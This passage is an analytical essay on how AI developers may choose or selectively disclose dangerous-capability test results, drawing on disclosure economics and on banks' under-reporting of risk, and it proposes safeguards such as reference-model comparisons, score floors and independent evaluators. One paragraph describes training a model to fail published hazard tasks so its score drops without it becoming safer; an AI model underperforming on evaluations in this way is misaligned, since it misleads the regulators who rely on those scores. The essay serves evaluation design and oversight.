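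*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of evidence, provided the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. If the buyer has time to consider only a few pieces, the salesman shows the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Milgrom mentions but doesn't study the case in which the buyer can't verify how much evidence exists. That case seems closest to AI testing, since a developer can run a benchmark privately and never mention it.

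A developer's silence about its test results is harder to interpret when some tests are inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller in this position, who can hide bad results by staying silent and passing for a seller with no clear results. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and 30% of tests are inconclusive. If developers publish only good news, there is a 77% chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous. A regulator should still worry about that model, but could be certain it was dangerous only if every test were conclusive.

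In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study someone who publicly commits to one test and reports its result, but can then run more tests in private and reveal only the helpful ones. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra tests, the tester can remove all suspicion by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing every result. If the audience doesn't know the maximum, suspicion can remain. The paper shows that when this uncertainty is large enough and the tester would gain from selective disclosure, the tester does worse than if it could promise to run no further tests. So a developer may itself benefit from a rule that limits or records its testing.

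A legal duty to disclose results doesn't guarantee that they appear. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to report their results to the US drug regulator within a year, and only about 41% met the deadline. Drug trials are also much harder to conceal than a benchmark run on a company's own computers.

Readers may not be sceptical enough either. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*), players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator who assesses a few models a year and rarely learns whether a clearance was a mistake gets very little such feedback.

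### Full disclosure doesn't make a test neutral

A developer who publishes everything can still gain from designing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct but must report the full result. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, understands the prosecutor's motive, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor chooses the investigation that produces the most convictions, the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

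In an AI version of the example, 30% of models are safe, and a regulator waives further safeguards when a model is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous. The developer designs a test that every safe model passes, along with three in seven of the dangerous ones. Then 60% of all models pass, and half of these are dangerous. The regulator can't do better by being more suspicious, because a model that passes has an even chance of being safe. But the test doesn't help the regulator either, because its decisions are right 70% of the time, the same as if every model had to have the safeguards.

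A stricter standard of proof reduces the developer's advantage. The highest possible pass rate is the share of safe models divided by the confidence the regulator demands. If 30% of models are safe and the regulator requires a 90% chance that a model that passes is safe, the pass rate can't exceed 0.3/0.9, or 33%. At most about 5% of the dangerous models can then pass.

The example gives the developer unrealistic control, because Kamenica and Gentzkow let the prosecutor choose any investigation. No benchmark designer can arrange for exactly three in seven dangerous models to pass, and a fixed tolerance set would limit the choice further. But their prosecutor must commit to an investigation before seeing any results, whereas a developer may already have tried several mixes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that someone who can run several tests and choose which one to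 disclose may still lead the audience to the same beliefs as someone who committed to a test in advance, because the audience takes the selection into account.

### Do developers want low scores?

So far, we have assumed that the developer always prefers a lower hazard score. This is plausible for a company just above a costly threshold, but a company might want a severe test or a high score for several reasons.

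Dangerous capabilities can be selling points. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who fix them, so a company may want to advertise its hacking scores. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it quoted the higher of the two ARC-AGI-3 results, although a high score on that test doesn't trigger any safeguards.

Liability can also give developers a reason to choose severe tests. If a model contributes to a serious attack, a record showing that the developer chose the most lenient of five benchmarks could damage its case in court. A developer who reported the worst case and acted on it would be easier to defend. The attack might also cost the company more, through lost customers and new regulation, than it saved on safeguards.

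Finally, passing a severe test is more convincing than passing a mild one. In the running example, a developer who reports 29% under the harshest accepted mix has shown that every other accepted mix would also give a score below 30%. A safety-minded developer may also want to know the worst case. Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI searched for the worst case by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible.

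The "Critical" cyber ratings that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are evidence that developers don't always choose the lenient result. A company that only wanted to avoid safeguards would have looked for a reason to give a lower rating. The ratings are much weaker evidence about borderline cases, because both models had succeeded on Zero Energy and a lower rating would have been difficult to defend. Developers gain most from choosing favourable tests when a model is a few points over a threshold and a small change in the mix of tests would bring it under. A "Critical" rating may also attract security customers, so it is hard to tell caution from marketing.

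A missing result is harder to interpret when developers have different motives. Grossman's buyer can infer the number of apples only because every seller wants the buyer to expect more. If some developers want a high hacking score and others want a low one, a missing score could be either too high or embarrassingly low. The motive is probably clearer in biology, because few legitimate customers would pay for a model that can help make a pathogen, so a missing biology result is more likely to mean that the model scored too high.

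## Which safeguards from bank supervision would carry over?

Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate capital requirements with their own risk models. A lower risk figure means less capital to hold, so a bank is tempted to report low risk, much as an AI developer that chooses its own test is. Three studies found that banks with more to gain do report less risk, though researchers disagree about how much of this is deliberate.

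### Losses beyond the reported risk

If a bank reports an accurate one-day VaR at the 1% level, it should lose more than that amount on one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors call such days exceptions, and too many of them suggest that the reported VaR was too low. The expected rate of exceptions is the same for cautious and reckless banks, because a reckless bank should report a higher VaR.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate 99% VaR should have 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average. The average across the whole sample was 0.54, close to the expected figure, but the average was only 0.09 in 2002–2006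 and rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

Begley and colleagues then compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. A bank that started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. By their rough estimate, such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions.

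A bank's equity can fall and its risk model can fail at the same time without anyone intending to deceive, because a crisis the bank is unprepared for can cause both. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) give this explanation some support. They found that the VaR figures of large US banks adjusted very slowly to changing markets and were too high both before and after the crisis. Banks that only wanted to save capital would be unlikely to overstate their risk in good years.

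Begley and colleagues used a feature of the rules to try to separate the two explanations. Supervisors count exceptions over a year, and the fifth one brings extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank that expects to cross this line anyway has less to lose from further exceptions, and so more reason to understate its risk. Banks with at most three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. A bad model would also produce repeated exceptions, but Begley and colleagues argue that model quality shouldn't change abruptly at this line. The gap was still about two exceptions among only the banks nearest the line. However, the group above the line has just 24 observations, which is a small sample for establishing a sudden jump.

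A bank can report a low risk figure without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varies systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the historical data, and that banks with low equity choose less conservative methods. A bank's choice of method closely resembles a developer's choice among several defensible task mixes.

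### Different estimates for the same borrower

The other two studies compare several banks' estimates of the same quantity. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in Germany in 2007, a bank allowed to use its own models bases the capital it holds against a loan on its estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. That probability doesn't depend on which bank made the loan, so banks' estimates for the same firm should be similar.

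*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new approach, moving their loan portfolios to it one at a time. For a while, a firm could therefore have one loan under the new approach and another, at a different bank, under the old fixed weights. Both banks estimated the firm's default risk, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

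For the same firm in the same year, banks estimated a 22% to 29% lower chance of default on loans where the estimate affected their capital requirements. Among the quarter of these loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans if the rules had used actual default rates.

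Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new approach, which suggests they knew about the risk. Even so, Behn and colleagues say their paper isn't about outright fraud, and they consider several other explanations. In one, a firm tends to borrow from the bank whose model gives it the lowest risk estimate, because that bank offers the best terms. The estimates on record would then be too low even if every bank's model were right on average. This "winner's curse" doesn't explain the higher interest rates, but it would fit the finding that the underestimation came mainly from new loans. Estimates for existing loans hardly changed when banks moved them to the new approach.

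A developer could also create a winner's curse by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one with the lowest hazard score. That score will on average be too low, because the choice favours versions that scored low partly by chance.

In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' risk estimates for 14,870 jointly made loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower default risk for the same loans. The difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the amount used to calculate a typical loan's capital requirement by 33%.

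To check whether banks with little capital were simply less cautious, Plosser and Santos followed individual banks over time and found that a bank's own estimates moved with its capital. The link was stronger for loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion because less public information exists. The estimates of banks with little capital also did less to explain the interest rates on their loans, so these banks seem to have left some of what they knew out of their reports.

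The most useful evidence on the other side is *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017), which covers 40 banks and 17,000 German borrowers. Banks disagreed widely about the same borrower, but only 5% of the variation came from some banks being consistently higher or lower than others. If the ten largest banks had used the average risk weights of all banks, their capital ratios would have changed by at most a tenth. Most disagreement between banks is therefore noise. But comparing banks with their average can't reveal an error they all share, and the bias that Behn and colleagues found was between two sets of rules within the same banks.

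Incentives probably lowered the risk that banks reported, even though the industry was closely supervised. They did so mostly through choices that a bank could defend one by one. Developers' scores may be more or less accurate than banks' estimates. If a developer understated a hazard score by a quarter, a model with a true score of 39% would appear to score 29% and would pass by falling below the 30% threshold in the running example. Most of the bank supervisors' remedies work without proof of intent, so they are worth considering whether or not such an error is deliberate.

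### Common portfolios and common tasks

Supervisors can compare banks' models by giving every bank the same imaginary portfolio. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) includes such a test with 15 banks, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) runs one regularly. In the latest EBA test, reported in *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), 43 banks valued the same financial instruments and calculated the risk of portfolios built from them. Because the portfolios are identical, any differences in the results come from the banks' models, data or mistakes.

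The EBA measures disagreement by the interquartile dispersion, (*Q*<sub>3</sub> − *Q*<sub>1</sub>)/(*Q*<sub>3</sub> + *Q*<sub>1</sub>). A quarter of the banks report less than *Q*<sub>1</sub>, and a quarter report more than *Q*<sub>3</sub>. The last column converts the average dispersion into the ratio of *Q*<sub>3</sub> to *Q*<sub>1</sub>:

| Risk figure | Average dispersion | *Q*<sub>3</sub> / *Q*<sub>1</sub> |
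|---|---|---|
| VaR | 14% | 1.3 |
| VaR based on a period of market stress | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge, for defaults and downgrades | 43% | 2.5 |

The EBA gives national supervisors a list of outliers, and the supervisors ask the banks to explain them. Some of the disagreement comes from unclear instructions. For foreign-exchange instruments, the dispersion of the basic valuations fell from 19% to 3% in one year, mainly because the EBA had clarified how banks should record one type of contract. The dispersion of VaR has also fallen, from 27% in 2021 to 14%. When the EBA recalculated VaR using one method and the banks' own daily profits and losses, the figures generally moved closer together but still differed.

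The AI counterpart to the banking exercise would be a common set of tasks that every developer must run on its model. This would stop developers from choosing a favourable mix of tasks, but it would not show how much testers disagree. The banking exercise applies different risk models to the same portfolio, whereas common tasks would be run on different AI models, so a gap between two scores may be a real gap in ability.

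In a closer counterpart, every developer and testing institute would evaluate the same reference model, perhaps an open-weight one, using their own tasks and elicitation methods. If most gave it a hazard score between 20% and 30% and one developer gave it 12%, that developer's tests would probably be lenient. A regulator could then ask for an explanation or distrust the low scores the developer reports for its own models. The reference model would have to be fairly capable, because a model that fails every task gets the same result on a lenient test as on a severe one. The regulator would also need to check that developers don't use a better procedure on the reference model than on their own models.

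Both versions seem to carry over well, but they share a limit. In its second round of tests, the Basel Committee stressed that hypothetical portfolios show only the potential variation between banks, not the actual variation. It also found that banks typically disagree more about complex positions, which suggests that testers would disagree more about long, multi-step attacks than about short questions. Comparing testers with each other also rewards agreement. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may report what they expect other banks to report. If every hacking test leaves out cloud systems, comparing the testers won't reveal the omission.

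### A floor under the developer's score

As Behn and colleagues explain, the Basel III reforms of 2017 set an "output floor" that limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The floor is 72.5% of the requirement under the standard approach, in which regulators set the risk weights. If the standard approach requires €100 million in total, the bank's own models can't reduce this below €72.5 million.

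For AI, a regulator could run a standard test and use the higher of the developer's score and 72.5% of the standard score. In the running example, the model scores 20% on the standard benchmark and 12.5% on the developer's favourable mix, so this floor would raise the developer's score only to 14.5%. Even a model that scored 41% on the standard test could stay below a 30% threshold, because 72.5% of 41% is just under 30%.

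A partial floor makes more sense for capital, which can rise or fall by any amount, because it gives a bank with a better model some benefit while limiting the damage from a biased one. In AI safety tests, a threshold leads to a yes-or-no decision, so a partial floor would only raise the threshold for any developer with a favourable test. The AI version should therefore be a full floor, under which a developer's own test can raise the official score but can't lower it.

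The main drawback is that developers would gain nothing from a more accurate test that gives a lower score. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting developers propose such a test as the new standard for everyone.

A floor's usefulness also depends on the quality of the standard test behind it. The first Basel rules gave all corporate loans the same risk weight, so banks had a reason to prefer riskier loans, which earned more interest for the same amount of capital. Similarly, a developer that knew the tasks in a standard test would have a reason to make its model fail them while leaving closely related abilities intact. If the developer hasn't seen the tasks, a full floor seems one of the easier safeguards to transfer.

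### Backtesting against incidents

In a backtest, a VaR at the 1% level should fail on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. The Basel rules that Begley and colleagues describe set the capital multiplier according to the actual number:

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Multiplier | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | None |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | The bank must show that its model is sound |
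| 10 or more | Red | 4 | The supervisor may suspend the model |

Even 250 observations a year are weak evidence of whether a bank's model is correct. If the exceptions are independent, a bank with a correct model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, while a bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in it.

Banks have also weakened the test through their choice of data. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks compared their forecasts with profits that included fees, commissions and intraday trading income, although VaR doesn't cover these. This extra income can hide a trading loss, so a bad model may pass.

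The AI equivalent would compare a developer's assessments with later incidents. If a developer claims that a released model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, a regulator would need 250 model-years of data to expect 2.5 such events. Collecting that much data would take 25 years with ten comparable models in use at any time.

A regulator can learn very little from a year without a catastrophe. With ten independent models, the chance of such a year is about 90% if the developer's claim is right and 60% if the true risk is 5% per model. Observing one therefore raises the odds of the developer's claim over the alternative by a factor of only about 1.5. If a catastrophe does occur, a higher multiplier the following year will do little to make up for the harm.

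A hazard score doesn't forecast the number of incidents either, because that number also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how good its safeguards are and whether anyone traces the harm back to it. A model that scores 60% might cause no incidents because few attackers have access to it. So backtesting in its original form carries over least well of the four remedies.

A regulator could still backtest a more common event, such as a new hazard score falling outside the bracket its developer published. Developers would publish a bracket for each score and say how often they expect new results to fall outside it. When a testing institute writes new tasks, or someone finds a better way to elicit the model's abilities, the regulator could check whether the new score is inside the bracket. If ten developers publish five brackets each and expect one in ten to fail, about five of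 the 50 should fail. A developer with too many failures would have to use wider limits on its task mix or a larger allowance for elicitation, much as a bank with too many failures gets a higher multiplier.

This would test the developer's judgement about other tests, and only indirectly its judgement about real attacks. Less serious incidents can give some evidence about real attacks, because a single case of misuse can reveal a kind of task the benchmark left out, but they can't show how much weight that task should have.

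The penalty also has to come soon enough to deter underreporting. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital can save money immediately by reporting low risk, while any penalty comes later, perhaps when capital is easier to raise. A developer racing a competitor could make a similar calculation about a release date.

### Independent validation

Before a bank in Germany could use a new model for capital requirements, it had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and get the supervisor's approval. It then had to validate the model every year. Behn and colleagues still found large underestimates.

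Behn and colleagues suggest several reasons why supervisors missed the problem. Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and assessed them one at a time, so each model had too few defaults to prove that anything was wrong. They also didn't see the loans' interest rates, which would have shown that the banks considered some borrowers riskier than their reports implied. Supervisors may also have been too close to the banks, although Behn and colleagues can't distinguish this from the ordinary difficulty of checking the models. The European Central Bank later started a much larger review, with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

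Outside evaluators of AI models would face similar problems, and the bank studies suggest how to reduce them:

- **Comparisons across developers.** An evaluator who sees results from several companies can notice a pattern that isn't visible in one company's reports.
- **Commercial information.** The counterpart of an interest rate is what a developer tells its customers and its own managers. If it advertises a model's skill at finding software flaws but reports a low hacking score, the evaluator should ask why.
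- **Choice of tests.** An evaluator who only reviews the developer's calculations will confirm that the favourable mix gives 12.5%. To find out that the benchmark's own mix gives 20%, the evaluator needs access to the model and the right to choose the tasks.
- **Appointment and pay.** A developer that selects and pays its evaluator can replace a strict one. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers.

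Outside evaluators may also report their methods better than developers do, though still poorly. Reuel and colleagues compared results that both a developer and an outside party had published. The outside parties gave the basic settings needed to repeat a test 16.6% of the time, and the developers never did.

Independent validation carries over well. It is also faster for AI models, because an evaluator can run new tasks on a model right away, whereas a bank supervisor has to wait for borrowers to default before checking a bank's forecasts. The difficulty is finding enough people who can write tasks that test dangerous capabilities, grade the results and keep the tasks secret, and who don't depend on the developers for future work.

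### What AI rules require on test choice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest towards independent validation. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must evaluate the most advanced models rigorously, with results that also hold outside the test. They must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their tests didn't draw out everything the model can do. But the Code doesn't prescribe a task mix or require scores under alternative mixes.

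California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far, if at all, outside evaluators were involved. They must generally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets developers choose their own tests and doesn't require a range of scores.

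New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its new oversight office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so its staff may be able to learn from the department's bank supervisors.

The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework to give it access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders can't tell who chooses the tests or how the government treats uncertainty.

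### A sample report

In the running example, suppose a public testing institute chooses the benchmark, the four groups and the limits on their shares before it receives the model. It allows each group between half and twice its benchmark share and reserves up to 10% of the weight for untested tasks. Because these limits are fixed, the developer can't change them if it prefers a different mix.

The report would begin with one line: **hazard score 20%, range 11% to 36%, RM 0.65, undecided at the 30% threshold.** The results by group would follow, with Wilson intervals for sampling error:

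| Group | Tasks completed | Success rate | 95% interval | Share in benchmark | Allowed share of tested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1–17% | 40% | 20–80% |
| B | 6 of 30 | 20% | 10–37% | 30% | 15–60% |
| C | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% | 20% | 10–40% |
| D | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% | 10% | 5–20% |

A second table would show how the range depends on the assumptions. The last row allows for better elicitation that could raise every success rate by up to half:

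| Assumptions | Best case | Worst case | AM | RM | Verdict at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested tasks only | 12.5% | 29% | 0.45 | 0.55 | Below |
| Reserve of up to 10% added | 11.3% | 36.1% | 0.81 | 0.65 | Undecided |
| Better elicitation added too | 11.3% | 49.2% | 1.46 | 0.77 | Undecided |

The developer could still publish its own score of 12.5% from the most favourable mix. But the institute would calculate RM from the same fixed set, including the reserve, and print the result, 0.95, beside that score. Readers would then see that the developer's score was very close to the best case.

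The report would also need a few facts that don't fit into a table:

- the tools, prompts and computing budget that the testers used
- every other test of the same capability that the developer ran on this model, including tests it abandoned
- the result the developer's tests gave for the common reference model
- the consequence of "undecided", which the regulator sets in advance.

That consequence could be a limited release, in which the developer offers the AI model only to vetted customers until further tests settle the question. Kerkhof and colleagues describe a similar practice in banks, which postpone booking some of the profit on a trade if it depends heavily on the choice of model. In this example, the institute would first test the AI model on tasks outside the benchmark, because the worst case exceeds the threshold only when the reserve is added.

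### What the report would cost

Publishing results by group could help an attacker. The table above shows that the model is best at group D, and describing that group in the report would save an attacker some experimentation. The institute could publish the rates under neutral letters and give the descriptions only to regulators and vetted researchers. Anyone could then recalculate the score under other weights, but the public couldn't judge which weights were reasonable. That limitation seems acceptable for biology, but broad descriptions are probably safe to publish for hacking, because attackers can find out quickly and cheaply what a model does well.

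Published tasks cause a different problem, because a developer can train on them. This would raise the score on an ordinary benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test a developer might train its model to refuse or fail the published tasks, which would lower the score without making the model much safer. The institute should keep most tasks secret, publish only a few retired examples and replace some tasks every year. When METR changed its tasks, some models' time horizons moved by more than half, so the institute would have to run old and new tasks side by side for at least one round. Secrecy also makes the institute's own mistakes harder to find, so a second institute should be able to inspect the tasks.

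Running the model is probably a small part of the cost of testing. The median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, although some tests need many attempts. Writing realistic tasks, checking that they work and measuring how skilled people perform on them take much more expert time. If developers used common tasks, they would share this cost, but any error in a task would affect every developer's score.

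The main drawback may be unnecessary safeguards. With these limits and a 10% reserve, a model with the same pattern of strengths would need a score below about 15% to pass a 30% threshold, even before any allowance for elicitation. Some models that fail would be harmless, and restricting a model that can hack also affects people who want to use it to repair their own systems. A regulator who finds this too strict can raise the threshold or pay for tests that justify a smaller reserve, either of which is more honest than letting the developer choose an easier mix.
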